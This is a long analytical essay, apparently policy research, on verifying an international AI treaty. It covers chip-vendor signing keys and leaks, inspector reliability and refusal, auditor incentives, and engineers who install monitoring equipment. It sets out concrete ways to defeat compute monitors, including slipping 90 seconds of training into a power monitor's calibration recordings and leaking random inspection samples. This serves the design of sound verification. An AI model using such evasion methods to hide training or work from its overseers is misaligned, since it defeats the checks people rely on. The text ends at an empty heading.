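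NVIDIA lists several certificate authorities for its switch trays, which connect GPUs to one another: a root authority, an intermediate one kept at headquarters, and further authorities for each manufacturing facility that certify the devices. The GPU chain also includes a provisioning authority that signs each chip's identity certificate. Misuse at one factory would affect that factory's products, while misuse of the root could affect everything beneath it. The maker of the switch trays' security module also certifies a key in the trays, so a second company vouches for one component, but not for the whole tray.

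NVIDIA's certificate system covers its network cards as well as its chips. If a treaty's network taps used those cards, NVIDIA would certify both the chips and the taps meant to check them, and its root custodians would affect two layers instead of one. The formula for shared people suggests that two layers alone would be tolerable, but a vendor that also supplied the power sensors would be as large a problem as the inspector.

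A single rule about trusted vendors will not satisfy both sides, because a vendor can threaten either the Verifier or the Prover, depending on where the chips are. If China is checking NVIDIA chips in an American data centre, it has to worry that NVIDIA will help the US government hide a training run. If the chips are in a Chinese data centre, China is the Prover, and NVIDIA could help the US government fake a violation or shut the chips down.

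Several organisations could vouch for the same device. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, has a specification with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. It defines the owner of a certificate system as an entity that issues device identity certificates under its own root key, which allows for an owner other than the manufacturer. A joint treaty office could perhaps certify each chip after examining it. This would help against fake chips, but the vendor would still sign the firmware.

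### Keys that escaped

The best evidence of how firms look after signing keys comes from ordinary PCs and servers. A specialist such as American Megatrends (AMI) writes the basic firmware code, a contractor adapts it, and a brand such as Dell or Lenovo sells the machine.

AMI supplied its code with a test version of the Platform Key, the master key that decides which other keys a UEFI computer trusts. AMI labelled the test key "DO NOT TRUST" and expected companies further along the supply chain to replace it with their own, but many shipped it anyway. *PKfail* (2024), a report by the firmware security company Binarly, found untrusted test keys in more than 10 per cent of tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade. The earliest affected image dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024. The report identified 22 such keys and nearly 850 affected devices, and the same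 key appeared in gaming laptops and server motherboards.

A public security notice had described the problem in 2016, so all of these companies could have known about it. The number of affected images fell between 2017 and 2020, then began to rise again. Each company could assume that another had dealt with the key, and a warning label inside the certificate did not stop the machine from starting.

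Binarly then let the public upload firmware for checking. *PKfail Two Months Later* (Pagani, 2024) reports untrusted keys in 791 of the 10,095 unique images submitted by September 2024, or 7.8 per cent. Pagani's own figure of 8.5 per cent is the ratio of affected images to clean ones. The sample is not random, because people who worry about their firmware are more likely to upload it, but the rate roughly matches the one in Binarly's own collection. The affected machines included medical devices, cash machines and voting machines. By May 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected device released that year.

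A test key is most dangerous once its private key leaks. An alleged employee of a contractor posted one such private key publicly on GitHub, in a file protected by a four-character password. It stayed there for at least four months before its owner removed it, and copies survived longer. Pagani calls the leak accidental.

Production keys have leaked too, including several for Boot Guard, Intel's version of the fused-hash check. In October 2022 a GitHub user published six gigabytes of firmware material connected to LCFC, including code from Lenovo. In April 2023 a ransomware gang broke into the computer maker MSI and released 1.5 terabytes of data. In early 2025 someone alerted Binarly to an update package for Clevo computers in which Clevo had apparently left two secret keys. Researchers found those keys in use on devices sold by Gigabyte.

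An attacker doesn't need to steal a key that is already public. Matrosov and Pagani also recount how Google's researchers found that AMD processors relied on an example key printed in a public standards document. The researchers could use it to forge updates to the processors' internal code.

These cases involve the firmware of computers rather than of AI chips, and NVIDIA may well protect its keys better than a laptop contractor does. The H100's designers also assume that the host computer may be hostile, so a compromised motherboard does not automatically give control of the GPU. But the cases do show that a company may be careless with a key even when a great deal depends on it.

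### The Microsoft key

Firms with big security budgets also lose keys. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators linked to China read email belonging to the US Commerce Secretary, the US ambassador in Beijing and others. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a report by a US government panel, traces the intrusion to a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The hackers could use the key to make their own tokens, small files that a mail server accepts as proof that a user has already logged in.

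The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens let the hackers use it to access essentially any account on the service, including business and government mailboxes. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. A list of what the key was supposed to control would have badly understated the danger, and any treaty body that maps its custodians' powers from design documents could underestimate them in the same way.

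Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced consumer keys by hand, and in 2021 it stopped doing so after the procedure was linked to a major outage. Staff had no automatic alert to show them how old the active keys were. The pause was meant to prevent further outages, but it left the company exposed to misuse of the old key for two more years. A treaty body that had once halted a lawful data centre by replacing a key would also be tempted to stop replacing keys.

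The State Department, rather than Microsoft, discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, using detailed access logs that it had paid extra for and an alert rule that its own analysts had written. Checking signatures would not have exposed the hackers, because every forged token had a valid signature. The department caught them through unusual behaviour recorded in logs that it could examine itself. The closest equivalent to those logs in an AI agreement is a power meter or a network tap whose makers have no connection with the chip vendor.

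Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses about how the key got out, including that an insider stole it while it was being created. Nine months later it still did not know. It found no evidence of a malicious insider and considered one unlikely. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation involving a file saved after a system crash. It had no evidence for this explanation but did not correct it until March 2024.

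That uncertainty would badly damage trust between rival states. Suppose a Verifier finds false attestation reports with valid signatures, and the vendor replies that someone must have stolen its key. The reply could be true, and an honest vendor might be unable to say more even after months of work, but a vendor that had given the key to its own government would say the same thing.

### Carelessness, theft or betrayal?

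| Case | What escaped | Known reach | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI test key on GitHub | Secret half of one Platform Key | 364 products by July 2024 | Carelessness, apparently |
| LCFC, 2022 | Five Boot Guard keys and one for a sensor component | 47 products | Unknown |
| MSI, 2023 | Four Boot Guard keys, 27 firmware image keys and one Intel key | 116, 57 and 14 devices respectively | Theft by outsiders |
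| Clevo, 2025 | Two Boot Guard keys | 15 firmware images | Carelessness, apparently |
| Microsoft, 2023 | One token-signing key | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | Theft by an unknown route |

None of these has been shown to be a betrayal. LCFC is the nearest candidate, because Matrosov and Pagani say the publisher's motive is still unclear and could have been malicious. In the wider PKfail problem, many companies carelessly left test keys in production machines.

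The recorded cases are decent evidence that error and theft happen at competent companies, but almost no evidence about how often loyal employees help their governments. Researchers found most of these cases because a secret key had turned up in public, where anyone could recognise it. An employee who signs a harmful file on his government's orders publishes no key and leaves a valid signature, so his case would not appear in a collection like this one, however common such cases were.

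### Why a leaked key can stay trusted

Microsoft could at least revoke its key, and did so on 24 June 2023, nine days after the State Department noticed something wrong. The hackers soon resorted to ordinary phishing. The revoked key even became useful, because Microsoft's own systems had stopped signing with it and any further use had to be hostile.

This worked because Microsoft ran the servers that checked which keys were acceptable. A chip with a key hash in its fuses does this check itself, and a blown fuse can't be restored. Some designs include spare slots for further keys, or extra fuses for revoking old ones, but engineers have to plan these before manufacture. Matrosov and Pagani explain that manufacturers can't easily update the hash in Boot Guard once it is set. The use of leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware peaked around 2023, and new releases were still using them in 2025.

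Even where a key can be replaced, the process is slow. Revoking a key invalidates all its signatures, good and bad, so the vendor has to sign every legitimate file again and get the new versions to every machine before the revocation takes effect. Lists of forbidden software can also be incomplete. Matrosov and Pagani found that one public copy of the UEFI list lacked entries that Microsoft's copy contained. Manufacturers who used the incomplete copy left their customers open to a publicly known bypass for more than six months. In another check, more than 67 per cent of 21,610 firmware images contained an expired certificate for one of Intel's integrity checks. The researchers saw no danger in that lapse, but it is hard to be confident that an expiry date alone will take a key out of use.

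NVIDIA has more options than a laptop maker. It added a way to revoke individual firmware versions in the generations before Hopper, and its online service can report that a certificate is no longer valid. When this happens to the certificate behind a set of reference values, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users that the driver or firmware is no longer usable and that they must switch to another version. That advice is sensible for a cloud customer, but under a treaty, whoever controls the status service could make lawful data centres fail their checks, by mistake or at a politically convenient moment. A monitoring device kept offline for security would also not receive notice of a revocation until someone delivered it by hand.

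Matrosov and Pagani note that using more keys means a single leak affects fewer devices, but fewer keys are easier to protect. They counted 154 different Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware and only six in Acer's.

The second advantage is weaker for a Verifier than for a customer. If each key has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, then on average 1 per cent of machines are affected, however many keys there are. But the chance that *at least one* key leaks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for n independent keys, or about 6 per cent with six keys and 79 per cent with 154. A customer benefits when a leak affects only a few machines, but a Prover needs only one compromised cluster big enough for the forbidden run, and can choose to train there. Separate keys would therefore help most if each covered too few chips for that run.

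### Would built-in controls add another key to steal?

NVIDIA invokes single points of failure to argue against certain hardware controls. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects to proposals for chips that someone could disable remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. NVIDIA's GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and much else, and the company argues that a built-in switch would be a permanent flaw that hostile actors could exploit. It says good security uses layers of safeguards so that no single weakness can bring a system down. It cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while giving the government access through stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and NVIDIA says the chip undermined users' confidence.

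Keys have leaked before, which supports NVIDIA's premise. A key that could stop a large share of the world's AI chips would be a very attractive target, and no company can promise that it would never leak.

It is a less convincing argument against every built-in control, because NVIDIA already holds a central power of this kind. Its GPUs run whatever firmware it signs, which in principle could include firmware that disables them. However, bad firmware does nothing until somebody installs it, and a careful operator can wait, test it or keep the old version. Operators would not have that protection against a switch that can be triggered remotely.

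Supporters of hardware-based verification reply that NVIDIA is objecting to something they have not proposed. Much of the argument has been about the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that location checks based on signal delay need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip's signed reply arrives t seconds after a server's request, the chip is at most ct/2 from the server, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres.

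The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* goes further and says that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. The passage it quotes is weaker, saying only that the bill may not be read as *requiring* mechanisms that could hinder a chip's function. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which fears that mandated mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities, says the bill also directs officials to assess whether more mechanisms are needed, including ones that check a chip's workload, slow the chip or switch it off. So NVIDIA has some reason to worry about what might follow a location rule, even if the rule itself is harmless.

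Accounts conflict on whether the location checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review interview, reports that Representative Bill Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. The bill may not require the use of signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, reads the March 2026 committee version as letting the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including periodic inspection.

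For an AI agreement, NVIDIA's objection is weak against controls that only *report*, such as a chip that logs its work or answers a location request, although someone with a stolen key could still falsify the answer. The objection is much stronger against controls that can *disable* chips, such as a requirement for a regular licence, because a thief with the licensing key could interfere with lawful work on a very large scale. A treaty would partly address this, since a Prover that signs it would know about the mechanism and could examine it first, but the hospitals and companies that own the chips might never have agreed to it.

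## When do inspectors and auditors become the weak point?

Software may accept a forged certificate for a chip that doesn't exist, but an inspector who counts the chips in the racks can discover that it's missing. Much of the protection against dishonest key custodians therefore depends on inspectors. The layers that don't rely on keys need them too, because someone has to check on site for power cables that bypass the meter, network routes that bypass the tap, and undeclared chips, which send no attestation reports.

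Harack and colleagues expect inspectors' work to be heaviest at the start, when they confirm that a data centre's building, hardware and connections match what the Prover has declared. Inspectors would return when the Prover wants to replace or rearrange equipment, when the Verifier asks to see a particular site (a *challenge inspection*), and at random. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose that inspectors compare chips' identifiers with the declared inventory, read the chips' activity logs and look for tampering. They model their seals on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each IAEA seal has a unique identifier, which inspectors examine on site.

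The opening inspection of a data centre matters most because inspectors use its record as the baseline for every later visit. If an inspector approves a rack with a hidden extra cable, that cable becomes part of the baseline, and colleagues who return a year later will correctly report that nothing has changed.

### Too many chips to look at

Harack and colleagues consider frequent inspection of every chip infeasible, and cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. If each inspection took ten minutes (an invented figure), inspecting that year's shipments once would take about 390 people working full-time for a year. For comparison, New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, allowed 18 on-site inspections a year.

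Random samples make the job manageable. Suppose the Prover has altered a fraction f of its chips, and an inspector who examines an altered chip recognises it with probability d. If she examines s chips drawn at random from a large data centre, the chance that she catches at least one is

P(catch) = 1 − (1 − f·d)^s

If 1 per cent of a data centre's chips have been altered, an inspector who checks 300 chips at random, and never misses an altered one, has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The checks take about 50 hours, and the number of chips needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre. But the sample has to stay secret until the inspector reaches the racks. Someone who leaks the list in advance can make the calculation worthless, even if they report every chip accurately.

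### How good are inspectors' eyes?

Inspectors typically miss 20 to 30 per cent of defects, according to Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories, who reviewed decades of research in *Visual Inspection* (2012). In her later experiment, *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85 per cent of the defective parts, but also 35 per cent of the good ones.

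| Chance of recognising an altered chip (d) | Chance of a catch with 300 chips | Chips needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 per cent | 299 |
| 0.85 | 92 per cent | 351 |
| 0.7 | 88 per cent | 427 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

The Verifier can easily correct for ordinary misses. If an inspector overlooks three altered chips in ten, sampling about 130 more chips makes up for it. The last row of the table shows the dangerous case, in which sending more inspectors of the same kind won't help. It covers an inspector whom the Prover has bribed, but also a team of honest inspectors trained on a checklist that leaves out the relevant kind of tampering.

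False alarms could do more damage than misses. At the rate See measured, an inspector who examined 300 chips, 297 of them sound, would wrongly flag about 104. A treaty probably couldn't survive that many accusations per visit. See tested people on subtle flaws in precision parts, so inspectors would probably make fewer errors on a task like reading serial numbers. They may miss more than her subjects did if a state laboratory has built a component to look genuine.

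Inspectors are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. A treaty inspector might go years without meeting a real violation. The Verifier could plant a few altered seals and record how many its inspectors catch. This would keep the inspectors alert and replace the guess about d with a measurement.

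An inspector's schedule also affects how many violations they report. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), analysed thousands of food-safety inspections in three US states. Inspectors cited roughly 4 per cent fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, and about 5 per cent fewer when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. They cited more after visiting a place with bad results. Some of these differences may reflect leniency rather than missed violations, and the effects are small beside the miss rates See found. But the host of an inspection has some control over the timetable, so a Prover with something to hide in one hall could schedule a long safety briefing and show that hall last.

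### The right to refuse an inspector

All of this assumes the inspector is allowed in. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) separates two kinds of nuclear verification that people who write about AI often mix up: the IAEA's checks on civilian programmes within a state, and checks between rivals under an arms-control treaty. He also thinks the main obstacles to good verification have been political rather than technical. The IAEA's rules on personnel show how a political obstacle can be written into an agreement.

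Under the agency's standard safeguards agreement, a state must approve each inspector by name, a step called *designation*. It can object when the agency proposes an inspector or at any later time, and the agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's board. States that accept the stricter Additional Protocol have three months to object to an inspector, after which silence counts as consent.

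In January 2023, during an unannounced visit to Iran's Fordow enrichment plant, IAEA inspectors noticed that two groups of centrifuges were connected in a way that Iran had not declared. Checking cables in a data centre would be a similar task, and both require an inspector who knows what the connections should look like. In September, Iran barred several experienced inspectors by withdrawing their designations. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said they were about a third of its core group of most experienced inspectors for Iran. Iran said it was responding to political pressure from the United States and European governments. Grossi condemned the decision but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

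The right to refuse inspectors by name let the inspected state choose which expertise the inspectorate could bring, although inspections continued with other people. Verification of AI hardware would be more vulnerable to such refusals than verification of enrichment plants, because the agency has trained enrichment inspectors for decades and nobody has yet trained an inspector for AI data centres. If only a dozen people could recognise a network tap that had been tampered with, a state could exclude most of them with a few letters of refusal.

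Iran later excluded inspectors altogether. Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, whose remaining inspectors left. Some returned from late August to sites that had not been hit. In November 2025 the agency still had no access to the bombed enrichment plants and could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. No choice of inspectors would have prevented this failure, because it came from their absence. It affected every instrument that needed an inspector's visit, including seals that nobody could read.

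A treaty can limit refusals of individual inspectors more easily than a complete shutdown of inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can strike people off the list of inspectors in advance, but once it is notified of an inspection, it can't remove anyone on the named team. An AI agreement could adopt that rule and also cap refusals per year. Some right of refusal would probably have to remain, because inspectors are occasionally spies.

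### Inspectors who also spy

Fear that inspectors would spy helped to limit the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that early that year the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections would have provided assurance because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they also offered opportunities for espionage. The two sides had other disagreements too. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

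The best-known case of actual misuse involves the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts. By the mid-1990s Iraq was hiding material from its teams, and the commission accepted help from national intelligence services, including equipment to eavesdrop on the Iraqi units it suspected of moving evidence.

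In early 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had intercepted Iraqi military communications for three years without the commission's knowledge. US officials acknowledged providing intelligence support but said it was meant to help the commission do its own job. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use it for their own purposes, such as following Saddam Hussein's movements. It is well established that intelligence services used the inspections for more than disarmament, but how much the commission's leaders knew has never been settled in public.

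How much the spying harmed inspections is harder to establish. UNSCOM's inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let UN weapons inspectors back in until November 2002. Iraq had obstructed inspections long before the spying became public, and it had other grievances, such as the sanctions and the bombing, so espionage alone does not explain the four-year gap. But the revelations gave Iraq an argument that other governments took seriously. When the Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999, it put the new body's inspectors on the UN payroll instead of borrowing them from governments. This made the inspectors' loyalty clearer, but many of the people who know most about weapons work for governments.

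How much of this applies to AI depends on what the inspectors are allowed to see. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about data centres, because a person walking through one can see the layout, machines and cables they need to inspect but is very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a much more intrusive approach called Whole-Lab Inspection, in which inspectors from the United States and China would work inside AI companies with read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and data on computer use. They could probably enforce rules that can't be enforced by counting chips, such as a ban on letting AI systems do AI research on their own. But their job would also involve reading a rival's most valuable secrets, which they could do without hidden equipment.

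Open national inspectors have one advantage over UNSCOM's. Everybody knows whom they work for, so the Prover can escort them and plan for what they might report home. An inspector who officially serves a neutral body is more dangerous if that turns out to be untrue, because both the Prover and the honest staff around her will have lowered their guard. (Screening such staff, and making sure that their instruments contain nothing extra, raises the same problems as it does for equipment engineers.)

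### The Gujarat experiment

Inspectors are often disloyal because the party they inspect pays them, which is a simpler cause than espionage. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when that arrangement changes in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee.

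With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers took 473 factories and randomly put about half under a new system for two years. It had these parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of from the factory.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

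Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, as one would expect if the auditors were making them up. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. The factories responded by cutting pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

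Many auditors worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly under the new rules. This is strong evidence that the terms of employment mattered more than the auditors' character. The experiment can't show which part of the reform caused the improvement, because the factories got all the parts together. A treaty that copied only the central payment might therefore not get the same result.

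An inspector sent by a rival state or an international body already meets one of these conditions, since the Prover doesn't pay her. But the Prover may still help choose her. A state that can strike inspectors off a list has part of the power that Gujarat's factories had, and can use it the same way, by keeping lenient inspectors and rejecting thorough ones. Assigning inspectors at random from the remaining names does not correct for this.

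Repeat checks are harder to use when the inspected party is a state. The technicians in Gujarat could return to a factory because the regulator had authority over it, but a state can refuse to admit a second team or clean up the site before it arrives.

The size of the bribe is an even bigger obstacle. A self-interested inspector will refuse a bribe smaller than roughly c·W, where c is the chance of being caught and W is what she would lose. If a fifth of her findings are rechecked and discovery would cost her $2 million in earnings and reputation (invented figures), the bribe has to exceed $400,000. Few factories would pay that much to hide soot emissions, but a state that would spend billions on evading an agreement could pay it easily, and could also threaten her family. The Gujarat results are good evidence that better incentives stop routine dishonesty, but very little evidence that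 they would stop a targeted approach by an intelligence service.

### Would moving inspectors around help?

Bribery depends on trust because neither side can enforce the deal in court. In *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004), Klaus Abbink tested whether breaking up relationships would reduce bribery. Students played many rounds of a game in pairs, one as a "firm" and the other as an "official". The firm could offer money, which the official accepted or refused before making a decision that could favour the firm at the other players' expense. Officials who took the money did not have to return the favour.

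In some sessions the pairs stayed together, while in others the computer re-matched them at random every round. Re-matching cut the average bribe by nearly half and harmful decisions caused by bribery by about two thirds. In fixed pairs, a firm could reward a cooperative official next time and punish one who cheated. Re-matched firms lacked this leverage, so they had to risk being cheated when they offered a bribe.

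Rotating inspectors would probably help against a data-centre manager who befriends the resident inspector over several years. It would do less against a government, which stays in place as inspectors are replaced. In Abbink's game, the firms could not share what they had learned about each official, but a security service keeps files. It can also pay each inspector as promised and let the next one know that it keeps its promises.

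Rotation also gives the Prover more people to try to recruit, which raises the chance that at least one agrees to help. A recruit who leaves after six months can hide less than one who stays for five years, but six months may be enough for a forbidden training run that the Prover has prepared in advance. It seems better to assign inspectors at random and at short notice, from a pool large enough that a recruit can't know where she will be sent. Sending inspectors in pairs is another safeguard, but it has its own weaknesses.

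### Who chooses the AI auditor?

AI companies are starting to hire people for a similar job. Harack and colleagues use *assessor* for someone who judges compliance from information rather than by visiting machines, a role that overlaps with an auditor's. A treaty would probably build on domestic audits, though they are not treaty verification, and the habits auditors form now may be hard to change.

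In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies regularly publish how they use their computing power, perhaps every two weeks. Each company would log its jobs, sort them by whether they make AI more capable, and publish the totals for a third-party auditor to verify. In their example, a company that slows down cuts capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its computing, so missorting jobs would be very profitable. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) divides the auditor's task into checking that the visible computing is used as claimed and checking that no other computing is hidden.

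Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not withstand serious attempts to cheat, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all computing, a company reporting 20 per cent for capabilities research might really be using 26 per cent, nearly a third more. They also want each disclosure to describe around 30 projects that the company says are not capabilities research, sampled at random in proportion to the computing they use. If 5 per cent of that category were mislabelled, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 79 per cent of the time, but the auditor would have to recognise it from a description written by the people who mislabelled it. A technician can check a soot reading by measuring the same chimney again, whereas the boundary between safety and capabilities research is a matter of judgement.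 An auditor who wants next year's contract can therefore resolve every doubtful case in the client's favour without lying.

The commitments companies have made are weaker. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting Semafor, calls it nonbinding. Each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there is no penalty for missing the date. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews come in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they settle the control standards.

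| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The factory | Random assignment | The company |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central pool | The company, as the auditor's client |
| Who rechecks? | Nobody routinely | Independent technicians, 20 per cent of readings | Not among the goals with deadlines |

The accord's arrangements for selecting and paying auditors resemble those of the system that failed in Gujarat. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited assessments of this kind, so she would gain from stricter rules on who may do the work, but the question is fair. Concern for reputation deters an auditor from filing false reports only if someone rechecks the reports and eventually finds the false ones. This weakens one defence of the accord, which is that large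 audit firms have reputations to lose and Gujarat's small auditors perhaps did not.

The Gujarat reform would fit this setting better than it fits treaty inspectors, because a domestic regulator has authority over the companies. A levy on the companies could pay for the audits, and the regulator could assign audit firms by lot. With only six companies and few audit firms able to do the work, a lottery would add little uncertainty, so most of the benefit would have to come from rechecks. If a second firm re-audited a random fifth of the fortnightly disclosures and always recognised a false one, a company that lied in every disclosure for a year would have a 0.3 per cent chance of escaping detection, but one that lied only once would have an 80 per cent chance.

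A foreign Verifier would also object that Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, co-chairs the task force that set the deadlines. Beijing is unlikely to accept the word of even an honest auditor if an American company chose that auditor under a process led by the head of American intelligence, and Washington would surely object to a Chinese equivalent.

Using two rival auditors, one from each country, would only partly solve the problem, because both would start from the company's own log of its jobs. If the engineers who maintain the logging software leave a job out, both auditors will check the remaining entries, agree with each other and sign. Only evidence from outside the log, such as a chip count or a power meter reading, can then reveal the missing job.

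## How much rests on the engineers who build, install and repair the equipment?

A power meter can reveal a job that a company left out of its logs only if the meter works properly, and several engineers handle it before it reports anything. Research on the method usually starts from a working meter. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes that nobody can forge the meter's readings. This is sensible for studying the physics, but a Verifier still has to obtain a meter whose readings can't be forged.

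### From design to repair

Nobody has yet built monitoring devices for an AI treaty, so the last column of this table is a judgement based on how companies commonly handle industrial equipment.

| Stage | What one engineer could do | Does anyone normally repeat the work? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose a part or setting that hides certain signals | Yes, but reviewers often rely on the designer's own documents |
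| Assembly | Fit a substitute part in some units | Partly: factory tests show that a unit works, not that it does nothing else |
| Installation | Leave one power cable outside the sensor | Seldom, once the rack is closed |
| Calibration | Record the wrong activity as normal | Seldom |
| Repair | Replace a sound unit with an altered one | Seldom |

Repairs give a dishonest engineer the best cover. She has a legitimate reason to break the seals, she usually works alone, and the data centre's staff want their machines back quickly.

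### Ninety seconds of training in the wrong recording

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows how much can depend on calibration, one of these engineers' jobs. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, training, and inference, in which a finished model answers requests. He then trained a program to recognise permitted work, using recordings of idling and inference alone. The program scores each five-second window by how much it differs from permitted work. Kimpson used a second set of permitted recordings to set the alarm threshold at a score that only 5 per cent of their windows exceed.

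With honest recordings, the check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways that were new to the program. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training inserted between inference jobs, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Kimpson then added some training to the recordings that set the threshold. Eighteen windows of it, among 340 honest ones, were enough to make the monitor miss every window of the best-hidden run, in which training and inference shared the GPU without either pausing. The number follows from how the threshold works. If a fraction α of the windows may exceed it, training pushes it up once training makes up that fraction of the recording. With N honest windows, the number of training windows this takes is

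t ≥ α·N / (1 − α)

For α = 0.05 and N = 340, t is 17.9, which rounds up to 18 windows, or 90 seconds of training in a half-hour recording. If the Verifier allowed only 1 per cent of windows over the threshold, to avoid false accusations, t would round up to four windows, or 20 seconds. Tuning the check to raise fewer false alarms therefore makes it easier to corrupt.

The corrupted monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training. A Verifier who tested it by openly running some ordinary training would therefore see it raise the alarm and find nothing wrong. Kimpson concludes that test runs have to resemble the hidden work they stand in for.

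An honest mistake can also stop the monitor from detecting what it should. In one version, the program learned from a single kind of inference, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idling. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during permitted work. The simple test would have helped here, since the monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training. When Kimpson left idling out of both sets, the mistake was obvious because the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the GPU idled.

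He advises having someone witness the recording. That makes the witness a human single point of failure, because if she is dishonest, or someone distracts her for 90 seconds, even an untampered probe and an honest analyst will miss the violation. She can't tell whether a server is training by looking at it, so she would have to control what software the GPU loads for the whole session. She would also have to return for further recordings, because a reference that Kimpson made from a few minutes of one day's inference wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days, and every new type of permitted work needs its own recording.

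A second team could make its own threshold recordings on another day, and the Verifier could use the lower of the two thresholds. This should defeat an attempt to hide training in one team's recordings, but it would also cause more false alarms. Kimpson did not test it.

Kimpson used one GPU and a small model, his disguises did not adapt to the detector, and he describes the corruption tests as exploratory. The exact amounts may therefore change at the scale of a data centre, but the weakness will probably remain, because it comes from setting a threshold on recordings that the Prover can influence. His probe also missed the current that reaches the GPU through its slot on the circuit board. He reports that gap, but an installer could deliberately create one by clamping the probe around the wrong cable and not reporting it.

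### Crypto AG

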